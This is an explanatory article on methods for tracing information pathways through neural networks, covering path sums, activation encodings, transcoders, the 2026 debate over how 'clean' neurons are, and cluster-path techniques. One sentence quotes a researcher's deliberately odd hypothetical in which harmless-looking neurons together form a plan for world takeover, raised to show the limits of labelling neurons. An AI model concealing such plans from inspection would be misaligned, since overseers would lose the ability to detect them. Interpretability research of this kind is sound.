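# Methods for tracing information pathways through deep neural networks

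## What a pathway through a network is

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Only some parts of the network matter to the result on any one input, and pathway tracing means finding those parts and working out how they connect. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that such research is needed because developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. In the 1990s, researchers were already extracting finite automata (simple machines with a fixed list of states) from small recurrent networks, and the survey likens recent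 work on language models to those efforts.

### Units, weights and gates

A layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A network in which every unit receives numbers from every unit in the layer below is fully connected, and is usually called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

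Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as their nonlinear function. It leaves a positive total unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) treats the ReLU as a gate that is open (1) when the total is positive and shut (0) otherwise, so the activation equals the total times the state of the gate. A unit whose gate is shut on a given input is a dead neuron for that input, though it may well be active on the next.

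Most networks for images use convolution. A filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the image and produces one activation at each position. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel, or feature map. Researchers often treat a whole channel as a single unit because all its activations come from the same filter.

Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own position. For each position the model keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The processing happens in attention heads, which move information between positions, and in MLP layers, which work on one position at a time. *Mechanistic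 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "A scared, winged creature". The model has to predict a plausible next word, presumably a verb, from the stream at "creature". Attention heads can bring in information from "scared" and "winged", and the MLP layers then refine the combined result.

### The output as a sum over paths

A path starts at one input value, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. A pathway is a set of paths. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a pathway as a sub-network that connects the input to the output.

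Counting paths is easy in a fully connected network. With d_in input values, d − 1 hidden layers of w units each, and a single output, the number of paths is

P = d_in × w^(d−1)

because a path has d_in possible starting points and then w choices at every hidden layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh draw a network with 2 inputs, two hidden layers of 3 units and 1 output. Here d is 3, so there are 2 × 3² = 18 paths.

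For a ReLU network without biases they show that the output is exactly a sum over all the paths:

ŷ(x) = Σ_p x_p · A(x, p) · v(p)

In this formula, x_p is the input value at which path p starts, A(x, p) is 1 if every gate on the path is open and 0 otherwise, and v(p) is the product of the weights along the path. The formula comes from multiplying out the layers. This works because a ReLU unit passes on either its whole total or nothing, so for a given input the network only multiplies and adds. Lakshminarayanan and Singh call the list of all the values x_p · A(x, p) the neural path feature, and the list of weight products the neural path value. The neural path value is fixed after training, so any difference in how the network treats two inputs comes from their neural path features.

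In an example with invented weights, the 18-path network receives the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Its first hidden layer has units A, B and C, and its second has units D, E and F. A has weights 1 and −1 on the two inputs, so its activation is 1. B has weights 0.5 and 1, so its activation is 2. C has a negative total, so its gate is shut. D has weight 2 on A and −0.5 on B, so its total is 1 and its gate is open, while the gates of E and F are shut. The output unit has weight 3 on D, so the output is 3. With two inputs, two open gates in the first hidden layer and one in the second, 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of the 18 paths are active.

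| Active path | Input value × weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A → D | 2 × 1 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| x₂ → A → D | 1 × (−1) × 2 × 3 | −6 |
| x₁ → B → D | 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) × 3 | −1.5 |
| x₂ → B → D | 1 × 1 × (−0.5) × 3 | −1.5 |

The four contributions add up to the output, 3, as they must. The largest is four times the output, and the other three together cancel most of it.

Biases complicate the formula only a little, since each bias acts as the starting point of further paths. In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a small network with biases that assigns an input to the positive class with a score of 3. The route through one hidden neuron adds 3, the route through another subtracts 1, and the remaining biases add 1. The paper proposes explaining the decision by the first route only, because mixing in a route that favours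 the opposite class makes the explanation inconsistent. This gives a cleaner account of why the answer was positive, but it leaves out the second route and the remaining biases, which also contributed to the score.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded from experiments on small image datasets that the gates store almost all of what a ReLU network learns. They froze the gates from a late stage of training, then used them in a network whose weights were trained again from random values. This network generalised as well as an ordinary ReLU network, but networks using gates frozen early in training did worse.

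Transformers allow a similar expansion. Elhage and colleagues studied small models that have attention heads but no MLP layers. A model with one attention layer is the sum of a direct route from token to output and one term for each head. This sum is not linear in the tokens, because each head's attention pattern, meaning how strongly it draws on each position, also depends on them. So they imagine running the model twice, storing the attention patterns on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. The output scores are then a linear function of the tokens. The fixed attention patterns play roughly the same role as the state of the gates in a ReLU network. MLP layers proved much harder, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness of their work.

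### Why nobody reads all the paths

In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) counted the paths from every input value to every output in several image classifiers, without listing each path. They set all the weights to 1 and ran each network once. The product of the weights along every path is then 1, so the outputs add up to the number of paths. All the networks take 32 × 32 pixel images with three colour channels.

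| Network | Parameters (weights and biases) | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, three hidden layers of 500 | 2.0 million | 3.84 × 10^12 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10^53 |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10^54 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10^136 |

A computer that counted a billion paths a second would finish the first network in a little over an hour and ResNet-18 in about 7 × 10^36 years. Parameter count is a poor guide to the number of paths, because an extra layer adds to the parameters but multiplies the paths. ResNet-50 has less than a fifth of the parameters of VGG-16 but vastly more paths. Ignoring paths with shut gates still leaves many to count. If half the gates are shut in each of three hidden layers, one path in eight is still open. Transformers also have many paths. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any one head or bypass them all at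 each layer, which gives 13^12, or about 2.3 × 10^13, paths before counting the MLP layers or token positions.

An algorithm can search for the strongest paths without listing the rest. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives each path an exact share of the output and uses upper bounds to discard unpromising paths before tracing them in full. On a laptop, its algorithm took 11 minutes to find the 100,000 strongest of 1.5 × 10^28 paths in a 12-layer network for handwritten digits. In a three-layer network with over a billion paths, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the output, but 0.1% is still about 1.6 million paths, too many for a person to read. The algorithm also can't handle language models at the level of single neurons. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, one table of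 the influences between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

Coarser units reduce the number of paths much faster. Liu and colleagues also studied an image network that imitates cells in the mouse retina, with two hidden layers of 16 channels each. Counting by channel gives only 16 × 16 = 256 paths per cell. For one cell at one moment, three of these paths approximated its receptive field (the pattern of light it responds to) with a correlation of 0.95.

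Tracing methods work on a reduced description of the network. They record activations while the network runs and encode them in a simpler form, for instance as one bit per unit for on or off. They then select the units that matter by a stated rule and connect them into paths. Connecting them is a separate problem because strong units do not always lie on strong paths. When Liu and colleagues built paths by picking the most important neurons layer by layer, they had to go through about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted to find the strongest ones. A method that runs on many inputs must also summarise across them. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern the whole network, with semi-local explanations for groups of similar inputs in between. Each step discards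 some information, so the last step is to check against the network that the loss did not make the result wrong. Some methods merge two of these steps or take them in another order.

### Correlation and cause

What we need to check about a pathway depends on what we claim it shows. The weaker claim is that inputs whose activations follow the pathway tend to receive the same output. This is a correlation, and anyone who has stored the activations can test it by counting. Khakzar and colleagues cite an early finding of this kind by Yu and colleagues, who found that the active pathways of inputs from the same class overlap significantly. In a fully connected network, the overlap is easy to compute. The number of active paths that two inputs share is the number of input values times the product, over all hidden layers, of the number of gates open on both inputs.

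The stronger claim is causal. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model, requires that changing only the internal quantity change the output in the direction the claim predicts. The standard test is patching, which replaces an activation, for example with its value from another input, and measures how the output changes.

A unit can easily be active without having much effect on the network's output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that edges and textures in a picture produce activations even when they are unrelated to the object being classified. In a digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found a neuron in the first hidden layer that was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". When they split its influence into the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score,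 they found strong positive and negative paths that nearly cancelled. The neuron would seem important from its activations and unimportant from its net effect, and neither measurement would reveal the opposing paths.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that papers repeatedly report associations in causal language, and warns that a third factor may cause both the activation and the behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends correlational work by comparing it to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing any genes, and where editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes. This defence seems fair for prediction. A reliable correlation may be enough to flag an input whose pathway looks unusual for its label, but someone who wants to repair a network, or explain why it gave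 an answer, needs a causal claim.

The gates depend on one another, which complicates that claim. In the 18-path example, the two active paths through A contribute 12 − 6 = 6, and subtracting them from the output of 3 would leave −3. But switching A off in the network itself lowers the total at D to −1, which shuts D's gate. If E has weight −3 on A and 1 on B, its total rises from −1 to 2 and its gate opens. If the output gives E a weight of 1 and F stays shut, the network then produces 2 rather than −3. Khakzar and colleagues warn of this effect. A pathway that reproduces the original output after everything else is removed may do so through neurons that were dead in the intact network, in which case it is not the pathway that the network used.

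The effect of cutting one path can depend on the state of the other paths. Liu and colleagues show this with a toy network that computes a + b − a × b, in which the product term needs one path from a and one from b. With both inputs at 1, cutting the path from a to the product changes the output from 1 to 2. If the path from b is already cut, cutting the one from a changes nothing. Both measurements are correct, so a causal claim about a path is incomplete unless it specifies the state of the rest of the network.

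## How activations are encoded before analysis

A researcher first has to choose which layers to record, which inputs to run and where in each layer to read the activations. For image classifiers, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, run the training set through a trained network and record each unit after its nonlinear function. They start at the first hidden layer whose activations correlate with the classes, leaving out the input and the earliest convolutional layers, which mainly extract low-level features. In a large vision transformer, they record only every nth layer from there on. They then compare each new input with this record.

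The choice of which layers to record, and whether to record them before or after the nonlinearity, limits what a pathway can show. A trace that begins halfway up the network can't reveal how the lower layers detected a colour or an edge. Recording after the nonlinearity also loses information, because a ReLU unit with a total input of −0.1 and one with a total input of −50 both have an activation of 0, although only the first was close to switching on. However, the values after the nonlinearity are exactly what the next layer receives.

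### Why raw activations are hard to compare

A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions produces 65,536 activations for every image. Two images can be compared by summing the squared differences between their activations, but this distance depends partly on arbitrary results of training, such as the scale of each unit's activations. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. It does make the unit's activations ten times larger and its contribution to the squared distance a hundred times larger.

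Activations also depend on position. If a cat in an image moves a few pixels to the left, the same filter responds in different places, and the two lists of activations may look very different. With text, a prompt of 10 tokens gives 10 lists per layer and a prompt of 50 tokens gives 50, so researchers have to decide which positions to match. An encoding should remove these differences and keep the ones that affect the output, but every encoding in use also removes some that affect it.

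### On/off patterns

The simplest encoding keeps one bit per unit. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, define the activation pattern of layer l on input x as the list

A_l(x) = [a₁, a₂, …, a_n]

where a_i is 1 if the gate of unit i is open and 0 if it is shut. An activation region is the set of inputs that produce a given pattern. For several patterns in different layers, the region is the set of inputs that produce all of them. If two inputs have the same pattern in every layer of a ReLU network, they lie in the same region for the whole network, which applies the same linear function to both (plus a constant, if there are biases).

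Craighero and colleagues join the patterns into a graph, the Activation Patterns DAG. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a pattern that at least one input produces in a particular layer. An arrow runs from a pattern in one layer to a pattern in the next if some input produces both, so each input follows one route through the graph.

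The network with 18 paths can serve as an example once it has its missing weights. Let C have weights −1 and 1 on the two inputs and no connection to D or E. Let F have weights −1, −1 and 2 on A, B and C, and let the output unit have weight −2 on F. A positive output means one class and a negative output the other. Six inputs then give these results:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activations of A, B, C | Open gates | Activations of D, E, F | Open gates | Output |
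|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 2, 0 | A, B | 1, 0, 0 | D | 3 |
| (4, 2) | 2, 4, 0 | A, B | 2, 0, 0 | D | 6 |
| (4, 3) | 1, 5, 0 | A, B | 0, 2, 0 | E | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 2.5, 1 | B, C | 0, 2.5, 0 | E | 2.5 |
| (1, 3) | 0, 3.5, 2 | B, C | 0, 3.5, 0.5 | E, F | 2.5 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 2 | B, C | 0, 2, 2 | E, F | −2 |

The graph has five points: AB and BC in the first layer, and D, E and EF in the second. It has four arrows, AB → D, AB → E, BC → E and BC → EF. The inputs (4, 3) and (1, 2) start at different points and meet at E.

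Craighero and colleagues group similar inputs by working backward from the last layer. Their algorithm first divides the inputs by their last-layer pattern. If a group contains more than one predicted label, the algorithm divides it again by the pattern in the layer before, and it continues as long as each division makes the labels more uniform. In the example, (4, 3) and (1, 2) stay together because both outputs are positive, even though they took different routes. The inputs (1, 3) and (0, 2) belong to different classes but also share their first-layer pattern, so the algorithm cannot separate them. Craighero and colleagues call a pattern like EF unstable, meaning the boundary between two classes runs through its region.

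The method was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with three networks of five layers each. The most accurate, with 32 units per layer, classified 98.3% of the images correctly. Groups of images with the same activation pattern averaged about three to five images, depending on the network, but the largest held up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were in groups of one. Small groups also contained most of the images that a network had classified correctly at one stage of training and wrongly at the next. A rare pattern therefore seems to be a reasonable sign of a difficult image, at least in these small networks. It would be less useful in wider layers, because a layer of 32 units already has about 4.3 billion possible patterns, and with thousands of units almost every input could have its own group.

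On/off patterns lose the strength of each activation. They can't distinguish (2, 1) from (4, 2), although the second output is twice the first. They also can't distinguish (1, 3) from (0, 2), where the lost information determines the class.

Many recent language models add a further difficulty, because their MLP neurons have no clear off state. In a common design called SwiGLU, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is

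Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish is almost never exactly zero, so converting activations to on/off bits requires a threshold. The activation, Swish(g) · u, can also be negative. With g = 2 and u = 3 it is about 5.3, and with u = −3 it is about −5.3. A rule that counts only positive activations as "on" would mark the second case as "off", even though the neuron affects later layers just as strongly in the opposite direction.

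### Six numbers per layer

Summary statistics describe the activations in a layer without recording which unit produced each one. One such encoding keeps six numbers: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and norm. The variance, σ², is the average squared distance from the mean. The skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by σ³, and it is positive when a few activations lie far above the rest. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Any layer, whether it has 10 units or 10,000, becomes six numbers, which makes a whole network easy to store and its layers easy to compare. Moving a cat a few pixels in the input image changes these statistics much less than the full list of activations.

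The six numbers carry less information than they appear to. For a layer of n units with mean μ,

norm² = n × (σ² + μ²)

so anyone who knows the mean, the variance and the width of the layer can work out the norm. In a ReLU layer the minimum is 0 whenever at least one unit is dead, which in a wide layer is nearly always. That leaves four numbers that usually tell us something.

Summary statistics mainly discard which unit had which activation. In the example network, the input (2, 1) gives A, B and C the activations 1, 2 and 0, while (2/3, 5/3) gives them 0, 2 and 1. The first-layer summaries are identical, with a maximum of 2, a minimum of 0, a mean of 1, a variance of 2/3, a skewness of 0 and a norm of √5. Yet the first input opens A's gate and the second opens C's, and the outputs are 3 and 2. On/off patterns distinguish these two inputs, but they can't distinguish (2, 1) from (4, 2), which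 the six statistics can. The statistics can suggest that a layer is responding unusually strongly, but they can't be used to identify a unit on a pathway. Kroeger and Bindschaedler compress a layer even further by replacing its whole list of activations with the number of the nearest cluster.

### Learned sparse features

On/off patterns are easiest to interpret if each unit has a single meaning, but many units seem to have several. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that appear unrelated. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean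 "bread", so neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs.

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with enough neurons for all its concepts may still not represent each concept with its own neuron. For example, it could represent one concept by the direction (1, 1) across two neurons and another by (1, −1). The two directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere, but each neuron contributes to both.

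In either case, researchers can train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active, and then reconstructs the original list from them. The features describe what a layer contains at one moment. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a one-layer transformer and extracted many features that people could interpret.

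A transcoder instead imitates what a layer does. It receives the same input x as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output y. In its usual form it has an encoder, which computes the features f, and a decoder, which turns them into a prediction ŷ:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of biases. The number of possible features is normally much larger than the number of values in x. Training changes the transcoder's weights, and leaves the original model alone, to make this loss as small as possible:

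loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × Σ_i f_i

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second adds up the features, which a ReLU keeps from being negative, so every feature the transcoder uses increases the loss. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. Published versions vary the nonlinear function and the penalty, but all balance accurate prediction against using few features.

As an invented example, suppose an MLP layer's true output is (3, 1). One feature has an activation of 2 and contributes (3, 0) to the prediction. Another has an activation of 0.5 and contributes (0, 0.5). With both features, the squared error is 0.25 and the activations sum to 2.5. Without the second feature, the error is 1 and the sum is 2. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 with the second feature and 1.2 without it, so training favours keeping it. If λ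 is 2, the loss is 5.25 with it and 5 without it, so training favours dropping it.

The error, y − ŷ, contains whatever the features leave out, and it is neither labeled nor included in the encoding. If the second feature is missing, inputs whose true outputs are (3, 1) and (3, 0) can receive the same code. In a language model, a transcoder with a feature for capital cities but none for particular cities could encode "Oslo" and "Lima" identically, even if the MLP layer treats them differently. The features are also part of the transcoder, so the layer may compute its output by different steps even when the transcoder predicts that output well.

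An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features still read from the residual stream at one layer, but they help to predict the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) f_k + b_l

where f_k is the list of features that read from layer k, and each pair of layers has its own decoder. Training adds up the prediction errors of all the layers and minimises them together. A model with 12 layers needs 12 decoders for ordinary transcoders and 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 for a cross-layer one, so training costs more.

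Cross-layer transcoders can describe a computation with fewer features than ordinary transcoders. Suppose that layer 3 detects a city and layers 4 to 6 strengthen the same signal. Ordinary transcoders may need a separate feature at each of the four layers, so a tracer has to follow a chain of near-copies. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature at layer 3 that writes to all four. However, the encoding then doesn't record which layer produced the signal. Two inputs could share that feature even if layer 3 produces the whole signal for one and layer 5 produces most of it for the other. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in their 2025 work on circuit tracing. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later repeated that work on a mechanism that researchers already understood.

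### Do language models need learned features?

Learned features are less dependable than they first seemed. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, teams extracting features from the same model were getting different results. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. *Methodological disaster zone* reports the complaint that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science, and notes that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and steering concepts in language models. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on some of the usual overall measures, so a good score does not show that the features reflect anything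 the network has learned.

This evidence concerns sparse autoencoders more than transcoders, but transcoders share the main weakness. Both require a second round of training, with its own random initialization and sparsity coefficient λ. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but it doesn't directly reward features that are stable or that a person can name.

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this machinery may be unnecessary. He claims that researchers misread the original evidence for polysemantic neurons. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to both cats and cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape, which a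 cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern during training and then develops related offshoots. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. These examples come from the long extracts in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, which also include the essay's main estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language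 model from Alibaba. By that estimate, roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main function, often with small offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. Cammarata does not yet understand another 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Poles are a sensible unit because SwiGLU activations can have either sign, but counting them can make the result look better than counting neurons would. If 10% of poles fail the test, the share of neurons whose poles both pass could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. A neuron whose poles both pass might still have two unrelated functions, one at each pole.

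The method behind the 90% figure is not fully clear. Head Topics reports that the percentages depend on thresholds. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and that a technical companion paper was still to come. More detail is available for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes a 2023 project, in which Cammarata took part, that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons automatically and score those explanations. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons at the time. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error on that figure is about four percentage points either way, so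 the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

For the same reason, thezvi objects to any claim that interpretability has jumped from 1.7% to 90%. The two numbers come from different models and different standards. Even the change from 1.7% to 70%, which concerns a single model, reflects both better tools and a more generous definition.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects mainly to the definition. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. One neuron in the essay tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The model may well represent this as a single concept, but a description that specific could also combine several concepts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty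 of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, unintentionally illustrates how someone with enough patience could find a label for almost any list. It imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the common feature is being made in Italy.

A label is more trustworthy if it predicts the neuron's response to inputs that nobody used to create it. The V-shape label does fairly well. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces, which the label "cats and cars" would not predict, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The critics lack such a test on a large random sample of neurons, with the rule for "one main job" fixed beforehand.

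*NeuronScope* (2026) collects the texts that strongly activate a neuron, treats them as a mixture of K groups, and looks for a separate explanation of each group. K can be 1, so the method allows for neurons with a single explanation, like those Cammarata describes. The estimate of how many neurons are clean depends on how the texts are grouped, since "diy" and "do it yourself" could be one group by meaning or two by spelling.

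Even perfect labels would not be enough to establish what a model is doing. Nanda also worries, in Hindustan Times, that a neuron that looks harmless could take part in something quite different when it fires together with another. In his deliberately odd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires alongside one for socks.

Tracing through neurons may also be useful even when each one has not been given a name. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits directly. This avoids the transcoder's prediction error because the model itself computes each neuron's activation.

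A circuit can be sparse even when many neurons are active. *Do we need sparsity afterall* found that individual MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, exceed a chosen threshold on 10–25% of tokens. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, this would mean 1,000 to 2,500 are active on an average token, far too many to interpret individually. The neurons were more orderly when ranked by activation times gradient, where the gradient measures how quickly the output changes as the activation changes. Some that looked polysemantic on one prompt also became easier to interpret when compared across similar prompts. The work is exploratory and covers few models, but its interventions had large effects that random controls did not reproduce. It suggests that tracing can use the model's own neurons if the next step, selection, is strict enough.

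## Pathways as sequences of clusters

A cluster is a group of inputs whose activations in one layer are similar. If a researcher sorts the training inputs into a few numbered clusters at each layer, an input's cluster path is the list of its clusters from the first layer to the last, such as 2 → 5 → 1. "Path" has a looser meaning here than in the 18-path network, because no weight connects cluster 2 to cluster 5. The first arrow means only that the input belonged to cluster 2 in one layer and cluster 5 in the next.

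### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

The idea grew out of *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), a method without clusters that measures how well the training data supports a classifier's answer. Papernot and McDaniel ran the training set through a trained network and stored the activations of every layer. For a new input, their method finds the k training examples (75 in their experiments) with the most similar activations, separately in each layer, and collects the labels of those examples. If the network classifies an image as a panda, most of the image's neighbours in every layer should be pandas. If they are pandas in the lower layers and school buses in the upper ones, the network has probably gone wrong somewhere in between.

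The method scores each candidate label j by its nonconformity, which counts the neighbours that disagree with it:

α(x, j) = Σ_l (number of the k neighbours in layer l whose label is not j)

It then compares this score with the scores of a calibration set of labeled images kept out of training. The support for label j is the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j). Suppose the network has four layers and an image has 75 neighbours in each, for a total of 300, and 290 of them are images of the digit 3. The nonconformity of "3" is then 10. If 300 of 750 calibration images score 10 or more, the support for "3" is 0.4. The method predicts the label with the most support, and Papernot and McDaniel call this support the prediction's credibility.

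This barely changed accuracy. On MNIST the method classified 99.1% of the images correctly, against 99.2% for the network alone, and it did slightly better than the network on house numbers and traffic signs. The neighbours also work as an explanation, since a person can look at them, but there are 75 images per layer to look at for every input. The method also has to store the activations of the whole training set.

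### Building a cluster path

İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, took up this idea and replaced the neighbours with clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler developed the method further in 2025. Both teams use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, in the following steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the trained network and record their activations in the chosen layers.
2. In each layer, pick K starting centres. Assign every input to the nearest centre, move each centre to the mean of its inputs, and repeat until the assignments settle.
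3. Store the centres.
4. For a new input, find the nearest centre in each layer and write down the cluster numbers in order.

In symbols, the cluster of input x in layer l is

c_l(x) = argmin_k ‖A_l(x) − μ_{l,k}‖²

where A_l(x) is now the full list of activations rather than the on/off pattern, and μ_{l,k} is the centre of cluster k. The result of k-means depends on the starting centres, so both teams restart it ten times.

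For example, with two clusters in each hidden layer, the best first-layer centres for the six inputs to the 18-path network are (0.25, 2.5, 1.25) for cluster 0 and (1.5, 4.5, 0) for cluster 1. In the second layer, they are (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 2.5, 0.625).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Open gates | Cluster path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A, B, then D | 0 → 0 | 3 |
| (4, 2) | A, B, then D | 1 → 0 | 6 |
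| (4, 3) | A, B, then E | 1 → 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | B, C, then E | 0 → 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 3) | B, C, then E, F | 0 → 1 | 2.5 |
| (0, 2) | B, C, then E, F | 0 → 1 | −2 |

A new input, (2/3, 5/3), has first-layer activations of 0, 2 and 1. The squared distance from these activations to the centre of cluster 0 is 0.375, and to the centre of cluster 1 it is 9.5, so the input falls in cluster 0. In the second layer it is nearer to cluster 1, so its path is 0 → 1.

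The paths and the gates group the inputs differently. The network applies the same linear function to (2, 1) and (4, 2), but they have different paths because the activations of the second are twice as large. The input (0, 2) shares a path with (1, 2) and (1, 3), although it belongs to the opposite class. Clustering the output as well would separate (0, 2) from the other two. Two clusters per layer is unusually coarse, but with any number of clusters, k-means groups inputs by distance and does not use information about what the later layers do with them.

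*Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues, 2021) describes a method similar to *PathFinder* and is a year older, although Kroeger and Bindschaedler credit *PathFinder* with first showing that clustered activations give informative routes. The older method represents each cluster by a probability distribution instead of a centre, and estimates how often inputs move from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer. In a fully connected network, an input's path is the most probable sequence of clusters overall. If an activation lies midway between two clusters, and inputs from the previous cluster move to the first 60% of the time and to the second 5% of the time, the method chooses the first, whereas nearest-centre assignment ignores these frequencies.

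Konforti and colleagues used 40 clusters per layer in a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They traced the misclassification of one car image to a layer after which similar images split between car and truck clusters. The rear of this car looked like the front of a truck, and the image moved to a truck cluster and stayed in truck clusters through the last layer.

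For convolutional layers, a method must also choose whether to cluster the whole layer's activations together or each position separately. İrsoy and Alpaydın treat all the activations as one long list, so the same shape in another part of the image can lead to a different cluster. Konforti and colleagues cluster each position separately, using the same set of clusters everywhere. This lets them match a shape wherever it appears, but an image then belongs to many clusters per layer and no longer has a single path. To keep the graph readable, they select the lower-layer clusters that best explain a higher one. They score each cluster by how often it occurs in the relevant part of the image, multiplied by the logarithm of how much more common it is there than elsewhere. For an image of a pineapple that a network had classified as a swing, the selected clusters contained vertical rope-like shapes,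 sand and foliage.

### Flow between clusters

İrsoy and Alpaydın display the paths in a Sankey diagram, a chart in which the width of each band represents the size of a flow. Each column of the diagram is a layer and each node is a cluster. The width of the band from cluster a in one layer to cluster b in the next is the number of training inputs that belong to both:

F(a, b) = number of inputs x with c_l(x) = a and c_{l+1}(x) = b

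Wide bands therefore indicate common routes, and thin ones indicate exceptions.

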